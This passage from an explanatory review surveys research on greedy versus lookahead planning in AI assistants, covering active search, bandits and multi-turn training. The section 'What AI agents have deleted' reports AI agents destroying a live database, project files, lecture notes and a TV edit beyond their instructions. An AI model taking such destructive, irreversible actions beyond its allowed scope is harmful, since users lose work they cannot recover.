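In earlier, more practical experiments, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to recognise states they couldn't leave on their own, such as having pushed an object off a table. The robots learned to avoid these states and to call for a person when they entered one. Labelling the states took little work. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a person can find the first one by repeatedly halving the record, which takes about 17 labels for 100,000 steps. On difficult tasks, the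 robots needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps of training, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods. But they still learned by getting stuck, which was acceptable only because a person could put the object back.

### What AI agents have deleted

Recent accidents with AI agents show how the similarity assumption can fail. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. A live database and a test copy can look almost identical, but only the test copy can be deleted harmlessly. An agent that judges similarity by their contents will treat deleting the live database as familiar and not ask first.

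A poor description of the situation can also hide the danger. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, describes a coding agent that deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, despite instructions to change only a test copy. The agent had misread where the copy ended because of a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another. Better planning wouldn't have prevented such an error, because a planner with the same mistaken belief would also have expected no loss.

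People's losses depended heavily on their backups. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. According to Cross, it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude recovered the files because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them. Tom's Hardware describes a worse loss in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. An agent with access to the production server reportedly wiped a television show's finished season, which then couldn't air.

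These press accounts of individual failures show that such losses happen, but not how often, because journalists rarely report deletions that go well.

### The cost of confirming too often

The obvious precaution is to make an agent ask before it does anything irreversible. The larger the possible loss, the more readily it should ask. Suppose the assistant can ask about the folder next week, when the person will know the answer, and the interruption takes away 0.1 points. If the person always reads the question carefully, asking is better than deleting now whenever the chance that they need the folder is above 8%. If the recordings were worth 1,000 points instead of 10, that threshold would fall to 0.06%.

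Asking before every step would be wasteful. If each question takes away 0.1 points, asking 200 times in a session takes away 20 points. If only five of those steps are irreversible, asking before only those five takes away half a point.

Frequent questions may also become less useful if people start approving them without reading. Suppose the person notices a mistaken deletion with probability $d$ and otherwise approves it. Asking is then worth $0.5+1.5d$ points, minus the interruption. In the experiment on everyday plans described earlier, people accepted unchanged 39% of the plans that broke a stated requirement. If they missed mistaken deletions at the same rate, asking about the folder would be worth about 1.3 points, still more than deleting now. If they noticed fewer than 40% of the mistakes, asking would be worth less than deleting without asking, because they would catch too few mistakes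 to make up for the delay and interruption.

Making the step reversible can be better than either. If copying the recordings to another drive takes 0.3 points of effort and restoring them takes 1 point, deleting now is worth 3 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 2.5 points. That is better than waiting, and it doesn't depend on anyone reading a question carefully. The copy has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it, as Baude's was. This works for files and databases but not for an email that someone has already read, so an assistant still needs approval before it sends one that could do serious harm.

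## How much can greedy help lose when the payoff comes late?

A greedy assistant can do badly even when it could undo every step. Suppose someone has 1,000 photos to label and an assistant has 20 turns to help. It can label one photo by hand each turn for 1 point. Or it can spend one turn writing a program, which earns no points by itself, and the next turn running it to label all the photos.

The greedy policy compares 1 point with 0, so it labels photos by hand on every turn and finishes with 20 points instead of 1,000. With a million photos to label, it would still earn only 20. The loss therefore has no upper limit, and the greedy policy can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible score.

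A planner that looks two turns ahead compares 2 points with 1,000 and starts writing the program. But if the program takes three turns to write, the payoff comes on the fourth turn, and planners that look two or three turns ahead also label by hand. However far ahead a planner looks, a reward one turn beyond that can't affect its choice.

The loss is limited if no single step can pay more than some amount $R$, but it can still be large. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, prove that over $H$ steps a policy with lookahead depth $k$ can lose at least

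$$R\left\lfloor\frac{H-1}{k+1}\right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Their example is a series of stages with two routes each. Both routes pay nothing for $k$ steps, and then one pays $R$ and the other nothing. The policy rates the routes as equal, and its tie-breaking rule always picks the wrong one. Over 100 steps it loses $49R$ at depth one, $19R$ at depth four and $9R$ at depth nine. The loss shrinks only because longer stages leave fewer rewards to miss, and the policy earns nothing at any of these depths. Breaking ties at random would win half the rewards, but not if the wrong route also paid a tiny amount at the start.

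### When the late payoff is information

The photo assistant could predict the result of each action with certainty. An assistant that can't may have to give up a likely success now to find out where there are more. Researchers study this trade-off in a task called active search, where the goal is to find as many members of a rare, valuable class as possible in a limited number of tries.

Suppose an assistant can recommend two films, one after the other. Two films are by the same director, and there is a 30% chance the person will like both and a 70% chance they will like neither. A third, unrelated film has a 40% chance of being liked. The greedy policy recommends the unrelated film and then one of the pair, for an average of 0.7 films liked. A planner starts with one of the pair. If the person likes it, the planner recommends the other, and if not, it recommends the unrelated film, for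 an average of 0.88.

This is a version of an example from *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012). The difference becomes much larger with more tries and larger groups. Suppose the assistant can make 100 recommendations. There are 100 unrelated films, each with a 2% chance that the person likes it, and 100 directors with 100 films each. For each director, there is a 1.5% chance that the person likes all the films; otherwise, they like none.

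The greedy policy recommends only unrelated films and averages 2 successes. A policy that looks two steps ahead averages about 49. It tries one film by each director until the person likes one, then recommends that director's other films.

Looking two steps ahead also fails if the unrelated films are replaced by pairs, each with a 2% chance that the person likes both films. A two-step policy can count at most two successes from any director, so it gives a group of 100 no more credit for its size than a pair. It chooses the pairs because they are slightly more likely to succeed, and averages about 4 successes. A three-step policy chooses the large groups and again averages about 49. Garnett and colleagues prove that for any two lookahead depths and any multiple, even 1,000, there are tasks on which the deeper policy finds that many times as many targets as the shallower one.

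### The treasure hunt

As with the two friends' travel days, information can be useless until the assistant has all of it. Suppose a treasure is in one of 100 boxes, numbered 0 to 99, and three face-down cards each carry a random number in the same range. The last two digits of the cards' sum give the number of the right box, so 71, 58 and 40 would mean box 69. The assistant has four steps, and on each one it can turn over a card or open a box.

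Reading one or two of the three cards leaves all 100 boxes equally likely, so a greedy policy ignores the cards and opens four boxes, which gives it a 4% chance of finding the treasure. A planner that looks four steps ahead reads all three cards and then opens the right box every time.

*Adaptive Submodularity* describes a harder version that defeats every efficient policy. It works as follows.

1. There are many maps, each made up of items that look worthless until the searcher has read nearly all of them. Each map points to a location, but only one map is genuine.
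2. Another group of items sets a mathematical puzzle, and its answer identifies the genuine map. The puzzle involves the permanent of a large matrix, a sum over every way of picking one entry from each row and column. Efficient programs probably can't do much better than guess the answer.
3. The searcher has enough steps to read the whole puzzle, read one map and check one location.

The best policy reads the puzzle, takes as long as it needs to solve it, reads the genuine map and always finds the treasure. An efficient policy can read the puzzle too, but it can't work out which map is genuine. It can check only a few maps or locations, so it will almost certainly miss the treasure.

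Golovin and Krause use this construction to prove a hardness theorem for tasks that aren't adaptive submodular. With $n$ items, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share of the best value much larger than $1/n$, or more precisely, a share of order $1/n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon>0$. Giving the algorithm ten times as many picks as the best policy raises this limit only about tenfold. The theorem assumes that the "polynomial hierarchy" of problem classes doesn't collapse to its second level, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP but one that most computer scientists believe.

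The theorem holds even if the value of a set of items is the sum of their separate values. In the treasure hunt, the searcher earns one point for the treasure and nothing for anything else, so the difficulty comes entirely from what the items reveal about one another.

Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search*, proved a similar theorem for active search. In their construction, a small secret set of items encodes the location of a large group of targets. A policy can get information only by querying the probability that an item is a target, given some set of observations. The best policy can make any number of these queries, but an efficient policy is very unlikely to find the secret set. As a result, no efficient policy can guarantee any fixed fraction of the targets that the best policy finds on average.

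The problem remains even when the reward has diminishing returns. Nguyen and Garnett (2023), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, studied searches in which each further find of the same kind is worth less than the one before. They proved the same hardness result for a wide range of such rewards. Even if each further find is worth less to a person, the assistant may still get increasing returns from what it learns. The greedy guarantee for adaptive choice requires diminishing returns from the finds and the learning combined.

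These theorems don't favour planning over greedy choice, because on the hardest treasure hunts a planner with any practical amount of computing time does almost as badly as a greedy policy. But in the examples with the photos, the films and the three cards, a few steps of planning recover nearly everything that greedy choice loses. Experiments on real data can show whether planning helps on ordinary searches.

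### Planning for the tries that remain

Exact planning isn't practical for active search, because with $n$ items and $\ell$ tries left, the work grows as $(2n)^\ell$. Jiang and colleagues proposed a shortcut, efficient nonmyopic search (ENS), based on the assumption that the assistant will see the result of its next try and then choose all its remaining tries at once.

Under that assumption, the best remaining choices are the items most likely to be targets. If $D$ is the set of results so far and $y$ is the result of trying item $x$, the score of $x$ is

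$$P(x\text{ is a target}\mid D)+\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\sum\nolimits'_{\ell-1}P(x'\text{ is a target}\mid D,x,y)\Big].$$

The primed sum adds only the $\ell-1$ largest probabilities among the untried items. The greedy policy uses only the first term, and the two-step policy adds just the largest probability from the second term.

With 100 recommendations left in the original film example, an unrelated film scores 0.02 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.00. A film by one of the directors scores

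$$0.015\times100+0.985\times99\times0.02=3.45,$$

because a success would open up 99 more certain successes. ENS therefore starts with the directors. As the tries run out, the second term shrinks, and on the last try ENS makes the greedy choice.

ENS accounts for how many tries are left, but it looks ahead only to what the next result will reveal. In the three-card treasure hunt, turning over a card doesn't change any box's probability, so a card scores 3% and a box scores 4%. ENS would therefore open boxes, just like the greedy policy.

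### What the searches found

Jiang and colleagues tested ENS on three kinds of data, starting each search from one known target.

- The citation data contained 39,788 computer science papers. The targets were the 5.5% published at NIPS, a machine-learning conference.
- The materials data contained 118,678 alloys. The targets were the 4% that can form metallic glasses, which are tough and resist wear.
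- The drug data covered 120 searches for compounds that act on a particular biological target. Each search included 100,000 compounds presumed inactive and between 200 and 1,488 active ones. The researchers described the compounds in two different ways, so there are two sets of results.

The table shows the average number of targets found in 500 tries.

| Search | Greedy (one-step) | Two-step | ENS | Greedy as a share of ENS |
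|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 141 | 155 | 189 | 75% |
| Metallic glasses | 450 | 452 | 466 | 97% |
| Drugs, first description | 289 | 297 | 303 | 95% |
| Drugs, second description | 255 | 261 | 276 | 92% |

Greedy search did nearly as well as ENS on the alloys and clearly worse on the citations. One reason is that 90% of its tries on the alloys succeeded, so no policy could have found more than 50 extra targets. Only 28% succeeded on the citations, which left much more room to improve. Nobody can compute the best policy for searches of this size, so greedy search may have lost more than the last column shows.

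Comparing the policies early would rank them wrongly. For the first 80 tries on the citations, ENS found fewer targets than the greedy and two-step policies because it was exploring. Its behaviour also depended on its budget. With a budget of 100 tries, it found 94.5 metallic glasses on average. With a budget of 900, it found only 89 in the first 100 tries, while the greedy policy found 91. By the end, ENS had found 815 and the greedy policy 798.

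Planning ahead helped more when results came back less often. Drug laboratories often test many compounds at a time, so *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) extended ENS to choose whole batches. On ten of the drug searches, the greedy policy found 270 active compounds and ENS found 295 when testing one compound at a time. When testing batches of 100, greedy found 208 and the best version of ENS found 264.

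### Faster versions

Calculating the ENS score directly takes more than $n^2$ steps for each try. Jiang and colleagues reduced this by using a simple prediction model in which each result affects only similar items, and by ruling out items that couldn't have the highest score. On the drug data, this removed about 93% of the candidates and cut the time for an experiment from about a day to about an hour.

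That is still too slow for millions of items. Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett (2024), in *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning*, trained a small neural network to imitate ENS. For each item, the network receives its probability of being a target, the number of tries left, and two measures of how promising and how similar its neighbours are. It learned from small artificial searches, where ENS took little compute. During training, the searches followed the network's choices, and the network was trained to match what ENS would choose at each step, so it also learned what to do after its own mistakes.

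The researchers then used the network on six real or realistic tasks, with 100 tries each. The clothing task simulated a shopper interested in three of ten types of product.

| Search | Greedy | ENS | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease hotspots | 48.2 | 57.7 | 57.3 |
| Clothing recommendations | 51.7 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| Metallic glasses | 88.8 | 91.1 | 89.9 |
| Drugs, about 100,000 compounds | 80.7 | 86.8 | 85.3 |
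| Drug-like molecules, 1.5 million | 11.2 | too slow | 15.5 |
| Drugs, 6.7 million compounds | 36.9 | too slow | 39.8 |

The network kept most of the benefit of ENS. On the largest search, it took 37 minutes to choose each compound, compared with an estimated 10 hours for ENS. A 37-minute wait would be far too slow for a conversation, but it is reasonable if testing a compound takes days.

The clothing result is the closest to everyday assistance, and greedy choice did worst there. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the greedy policy tends to get stuck in a small region of targets. A shop assistant who worked this way would keep offering variations on the first thing a customer liked.

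### Language-model agents that choose step by step

Many language-model agents choose each action by which next step looks best. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes them greedy, however well they reason about each step. Their main proposition covers any rule that gives each action a score $\hat u(s,a)$ and takes the action with the highest score. If the rule prefers action $a$ to action $b$ in some state, there is a task in which $a$ leads to a dead end, while $b$ gives no immediate reward but leads to a state where the next action gives a reward of $M$. The rule gets 0 and the best policy gets $M$, which can be arbitrarily large.

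Keeping several partial plans doesn't solve this if the agent ranks them by the same scores. Beam search keeps the $B$ highest-scoring partial plans and drops the rest. If $B+1$ dead ends score higher than the right action, beam search drops the right action on the first step.

The paper also proves that "one-step lookahead" is enough to solve the task. Wang and colleagues' one-step lookahead simulates an action and also counts the reward available in the next state, so it has a lookahead depth of two as defined here. In the active-search papers, by contrast, a one-step policy is greedy.

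The proposition is a worst-case result, so it provides limited evidence about real agents. Its task is constructed to make a fixed set of scores fail. A language model may have learned scores that partly reflect an action's long-run value, so the argument depends on how often real agents fail in this way.

To measure this, the researchers had agents answer questions by following links through a database of facts. They ensured a path to the answer existed and changed only how the agent chose its next link. They used Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, all from 2024. A "trap" was a first link that scored among the best but led away from the answer or to a much longer route, even though a better link was available.

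| Policy | Took a trap first | Recovered after first error | Accuracy: CWQ | Accuracy: WebQSP | Accuracy: GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| Lookahead (depth two) | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% |

CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA are sets of questions, and the accuracies are averages over the four models and two agent designs. In a further test, the researchers chose the first link themselves. The policies did about equally well after a correct link, and all of them failed after a trap. This is good evidence that early choices caused much of the difference.

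The paper proposes a method called FLARE. At each decision, a language model suggests up to eight actions, and the agent simulates 16 continuations of up to three steps. A language model then scores whole continuations by comparing them with one another. The agent averages these scores for each first action, takes the action with the highest average and plans again from the new state. With FLARE, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat step-by-step GPT-4o in five of six comparisons and was 0.1 percentage points behind in the other.

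We can't attribute FLARE's lead over the depth-two policy to depth alone, because FLARE also evaluates whole continuations instead of adding up single-step scores. The depth-two policy beats step-by-step choice by 5 to 7 percentage points, and that comparison is closer to a test of looking ahead.

Wang and colleagues also tested agents on ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks. An agent that chose step by step succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% by reasoning in text before acting, without tree search. Training on long-term results can apparently give an agent much of the foresight it needs to choose well step by step.

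The question-answering agents also knew exactly where each link would lead, while an assistant often can't predict the results of its actions so exactly. Wang and colleagues didn't test planning when important facts are hidden. An assistant that is unsure what someone wants would have to simulate that person's answers as well as the results of its own actions, and errors in those simulations could mislead it.

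## Is looking further ahead always better?

Deeper planning helped the film recommender and the question-answering agents, but it made almost no difference to the kitchen assistant. Planning less far ahead can work as well or better because many tasks need little planning, long plans rely on predictions that may be wrong, and the information a planner would seek sometimes arrives anyway.

### How much planning do ordinary tasks need?

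Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied 155 computer games: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection and 33 grid puzzles. Each game lasted between 10 and 200 steps, and every action had a predictable effect. The researchers listed every state each game could reach, often millions, so they could calculate the best policy exactly.

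They then scored each action by the average total reward an agent would get by taking it and choosing at random for the rest of the game. Always taking the highest-scoring action was optimal in 104 of the 155 games, about two-thirds.

This rule is very different from maximising immediate reward. Suppose the assistant with 1,000 photos to label has three turns left. If it writes the program first and then chooses at random between labelling by hand and running the program, it labels about 750 photos on average. If it labels a photo by hand first and then chooses at random, it averages about 252. An assistant following this rule therefore writes the program, which an assistant maximising immediate reward never does.

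The rule can fail when an action is worth taking only if the agent acts well later. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can take 10 points and end the task, or take 9 points and choose again. Points at each step count for 90% as much as points at the step before, so taking 9 points every time is worth 90. But if the agent scores its actions as though it will get nothing afterwards, it takes the 10 points and ends the task. Planning two steps exactly is enough to correct this, because taking 9 points and then 10 is worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18.

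The effective horizon measures how much exact planning a game needs. An agent tries every sequence of $k$ actions, follows each sequence with $m$ random runs to the end of the game, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward. If $A$ is the number of available actions, the effective horizon is the smallest possible value of

$$H=k+\log_A m,$$

where $m$ is the number of runs the agent needs to find an optimal policy at least half the time. The logarithm converts the random runs into an equivalent number of planning steps. For a game of $T$ steps, the agent needs $T^2A^H$ steps of practice in total, whereas the worst case for any method is about $\tfrac12TA^T$.

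In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the player has three actions and the effective horizon is at most 10.2, so about 180 million steps of practice are enough, compared with 10²⁵ in the worst case.

Delaying rewards doesn't necessarily lengthen the effective horizon. If each correct action raises the final score, the agent can use random runs to tell better actions from worse ones, even when it gets all its points at the end. But if only one exact sequence of actions earns anything, random runs almost never find it, and the effective horizon is about as long as the game.

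The property also helps explain which games are easy to learn. PPO, the trial-and-error method that did poorly as a Minecraft assistant, found an optimal policy in 77% of the games where the random-play scores were a perfect guide and in 29% of the others.

*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reran the test with a 25% chance at every step that the game would repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one. In more than half of the games, choosing actions by their random-play scores still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. Many of the others needed only two to five steps of planning.

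*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves a similar result for language models that solve math problems and are rewarded only for a correct final answer. The random-play score of a step is the chance that a random continuation ends in a correct answer. That chance is above zero exactly when a correct answer is still reachable, so choosing the highest-scoring step always keeps a correct answer reachable. In practice, the chance may be far too small to estimate from random runs.

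These results don't apply directly to an assistant that is unsure what someone wants. Random later actions don't depend on what the assistant has learned, so scoring a question by random play leaves out the value of knowing the answer.

### Why longer plans can be worse

A planner that works from an imperfect model tends to choose plans that the model overrates. Suppose every plan is really worth 0 points, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. With two actions per step, there are two one-step plans and 1,024 ten-step plans. On average, the best-looking one-step plan appears to be worth 0.56 points, and the best-looking ten-step plan about 3.2. The ten-step planner might therefore turn down a certain 2 points for a plan worth nothing.

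Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, compare planning far ahead with an inaccurate model to overfitting in statistics, where a very flexible formula matches the noise in a small sample. They use the discount factor to set how far ahead an agent plans, which is about 100 steps at 0.99 and only two or three at 0.6. They prove that as the planning horizon grows, the number of policies that could look best under some model rises from one to almost all of them.

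Their upper limit on the agent's loss has two parts. The loss from ignoring late rewards falls to zero as the planning horizon approaches the true one. The loss from errors in the model grows with the planning horizon and the number of policies that could look best, and shrinks as the agent gets more data. The limit is therefore usually lowest at an intermediate horizon, and this best horizon lengthens as data accumulate.

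One experiment used 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The agent built a model from between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour, then planned perfectly within that model. The best discount factor for planning averaged less than about 0.65, equivalent to looking no more than three steps ahead. This best value rose with the amount of data, as the theory predicts.

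Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in RockSample, a standard test in which a robot must work out which rocks are worth collecting. The planner had an accurate model but could only sample some of the possible futures. It did best at an intermediate lookahead depth with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 samples, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. So even an assistant with a perfect model of its task can do worse by looking further ahead if its computing time is limited.

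Lefebvre and Durand (2025) conclude in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that a shorter planning horizon may be especially useful when the agent can't see the full state. An assistant is in this position when the person's goal is hidden.

In the 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl found another version of the problem in artificial games where searching deeper led to worse moves, according to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022). Later researchers found that this is most likely when there are many possible moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the program's scoring rule can give only a few different scores. It is uncommon in real games but occurs in parts of chess and some variants of the board game Kalah.

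### Tests on recent AI agents

An agent that uses a language model to predict the results of its actions has an imperfect model of this kind. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared several ways of choosing actions in a small simulated world.

| Method | Score | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps ahead, using program code to predict results | 7.5 | 0.03 seconds |
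| Simple rule, no looking ahead | 5.0 | none |
| Random actions | 3.8 | – |
| Two steps ahead, using a language model to predict results | 0.0 | 86 seconds |

The code predicted results so well that planning with it scored as high as planning with the real rules. The language model's score of zero may exaggerate its errors, because whenever the software couldn't read a prediction, it treated the action as having no effect.

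Better information can make it worthwhile to look further ahead. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on websites and desktop software. Given two screens, the models picked the one that would follow an action 77% to 86% of the time. But only 50% to 65% of their plans for whole tasks matched the correct procedure. Giving them relevant tutorials raised this to between 85% and 95%. When agents used such predictions to choose actions, those without tutorials did worse if they looked more than two steps ahead, while those with tutorials improved up to three steps.

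In robot control, performance also peaks and then falls as the planner looks further ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) kept a trained model fixed and varied only the planning horizon. On four simulated tasks, the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. Compared with the standard six steps, planning 20 steps ahead took three to five times as long and lowered performance on three of the tasks by 9% to 86%. The planner observed the real result of each action and then planned again, so it never needed to predict the whole task accurately.

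A model's accuracy one step ahead doesn't reliably predict how well it will support a long plan. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), the most accurate of three models by that measure was the worst for long-range planning. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) estimates how errors build up from each state and plans further ahead only where the model stays accurate. This made learning more efficient than using a fixed horizon or no model.

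Even perfect predictions may not help an agent that uses them badly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let agents try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. The tasks included navigation, moving objects with a robot arm and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Most models did worse on average with this option, though those in the GPT-5 family did not. Some models rarely used the copy, while others misread the results or overrode them with their own confident reasoning.

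Spending more on planning doesn't always produce better plans, either. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared ways of prompting and organising four language models on problems that needed 2 to 30 actions. The most expensive methods cost up to 20 or 30 times as much without raising the average success rate. The most common failure was choosing an action that was impossible in the current state, which a simple automatic check could have blocked.

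None of this contradicts the gains that Wang and colleagues found from looking ahead, because their agents could do so without prediction errors.

### How a greedy recommender gets stuck

An assistant that makes the same kind of choice many times also learns from the results. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. The assistant sees how well its chosen option works but not how the others would have done, so a greedy assistant may never find out that another option is better.

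Suppose 70% of people like option A and 50% like option B, but the assistant doesn't know this. It tries each option once, then always recommends the one with the better record. There is a 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% chance that the first person dislikes A and the second likes B. A's record is then 0%, and B's can never fall that low because it already includes one success, so the assistant recommends B forever. Over 1,000 people, this loses about 200 likes. Because it happens 15% of the time, the average loss from this mistake is about 30 likes.

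Trying each option on 50 people before settling on one would lose only about 13 likes on average, including the small risk of choosing wrongly. But the people who get option B during the trial bear most of that loss, and the benefit goes to people who come later. In medicine, it may be unethical to give a patient a treatment that looks worse in order to learn about it.

### When varied users do the exploring

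Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, showed that a greedy learner doesn't need to experiment deliberately if its users differ enough. Suppose an assistant chooses between short and detailed replies, and the value of each depends on how experienced and how rushed the user is. An assistant that underrates detailed replies may still rate them best for patient beginners. It gives them to those users, learns that they work better than expected, and starts offering them to others.

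The formal condition is called "covariate diversity". Whatever the learner currently believes, the users for whom each option looks best must vary enough to reveal how every relevant trait affects the result. Under this condition and standard assumptions, with two options and rewards that depend linearly on the traits, the greedy learner's total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. No method can beat this by more than a constant factor. With more than two options, or without enough diversity, the proof guarantees only some chance of success.

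Kannan and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem*, found that greedy learning can succeed with only a little random variation in users' traits. They let an adversary choose the traits and then added random noise. The upper bound on greedy learning's regret doubles when the noise is halved.

The greedy method has also done well on real data. In a comparison by Bietti and others, cited by Bastani and colleagues, it beat a wide range of exploring methods on more than 400 of 524 public data sets.

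Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when greedy learning succeeds in problems with a finite number of possible reward patterns. The obstacle is what they call a decoy, a false account of the options that makes a worse option look best and correctly predicts how that option will perform.

In the example above, "50% like B and 40% like A" is a decoy. An assistant that recommends only B will see 50% of people like it, as the false account predicts, so nothing it sees will correct its mistake about A. If the assistant knew that the two percentages added up to 120%, it could rule out the decoy and work out from B's results that 70% of people would like A.

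Slivkins and colleagues prove that if there is no decoy, the greedy learner's average regret approaches zero whatever data it starts with. If there is a decoy, then for some starting data the learner has a nonzero, though possibly very small, chance of choosing the worse option forever. They also show that problems without decoys are easy for any reasonable learning method, which explains why greedy learning succeeds on them.

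Decoys exist in almost all cases of several standard problems where every user is alike, including problems where similar options have similar rewards. They disappear when users vary enough and rewards depend linearly on known traits, because results from one group of users then help predict results for very different groups. If results are informative only about similar users and options, decoys are common even when users vary.

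An assistant that serves one person may get little of this variety. If the person makes the same request every day and is content with the usual answer, a greedy assistant may never discover that they would prefer a different one.

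## Does training an assistant for the next reply make it worse, or safer?

Training can make a language model short-sighted even if the model can reason about the future. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people compare replies to the same message, and the developer trains the model to write replies that people rate highly. Usually, the model sees the conversation so far, writes one reply and gets one score, which doesn't depend on how the conversation would have continued.

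Single-reply training maximises the rating $R(m_j\mid h_j)$ of the model's reply $m_j$, given the conversation $h_j$ up to the person's $j$-th message. The person cares about $R^*(t_{1:K}\mid g)$, which measures how well all $K$ turns of the conversation serve their goal $g$. If raters prefer an immediate draft, training teaches the model to write one, even if it can work out that asking a question now would lead to a better document three turns later.

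Raters can also look ahead. If they rate a clarifying question highly because it will save trouble later, the model learns to ask such questions. How short-sighted the model becomes therefore depends on what raters consider as well as how many turns the training covers.

### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating the rest of the conversation. Another language model plays a user with a goal that the assistant can't see. The two continue for up to $w$ more turns, and the reply's reward is the expected score of the resulting conversation:

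$$\mathbb{E}\big[R^*(t_{1:j}\cup t_{\text{future}}\mid g)\big].$$

The score combines success at the task with a language-model judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was. It also subtracts up to one point for the amount of text the user has to read and write.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to help with documents, code and maths. They scored the documents by how closely their wording matched an article the simulated user had in mind.

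| Measure | Original model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: match with target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the model told to ask questions, with absolute gains of about 2 to 4 points. The large gain in interactivity is less surprising, because the training reward included a similar rating.

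On the document task, simulating one to three turns gave better documents, with less text to read, than any of three rewards for the immediate reply. Longer simulations generally helped, and two turns gave a good balance between performance and computation.

In one coding example, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words. One reply supplied a program that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested, while another asked what the user needed. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the program. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. After two or three simulated turns, the question scored much higher because the user's answer led to a correct program.

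In a study of 201 people writing blog posts, creative pieces or personal statements, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original model. They spent 15.6% less time than with a model told to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. Some people complained that CollabLLM asked them to repeat information.

On a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also asked more often when no clarification was needed, answering only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. Unlike the methods that choose questions by information gain, it has no explicit belief distribution from which to calculate how useful an answer would be.

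### When the simulated user is unrealistic

A simulated conversation is useful for training only if the simulated user behaves enough like a real one. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users. One was a language model told to role-play a person, as in CollabLLM, and another was a language model trained on messages real people sent to chatbots. Everything else stayed the same, and the reward covered whole conversations of up to five turns.

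The researchers then had 283 people work on a piece of writing and choose between assistants' replies as they went. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so there was no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing user.

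Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the realistic user, the same assistant scored 72.9, while an assistant trained with the realistic user scored 82.5. Role-playing models tend to write clear, cooperative messages, while real people may leave out information, rephrase things confusingly or become frustrated. Using a larger language model to play the user didn't significantly help.

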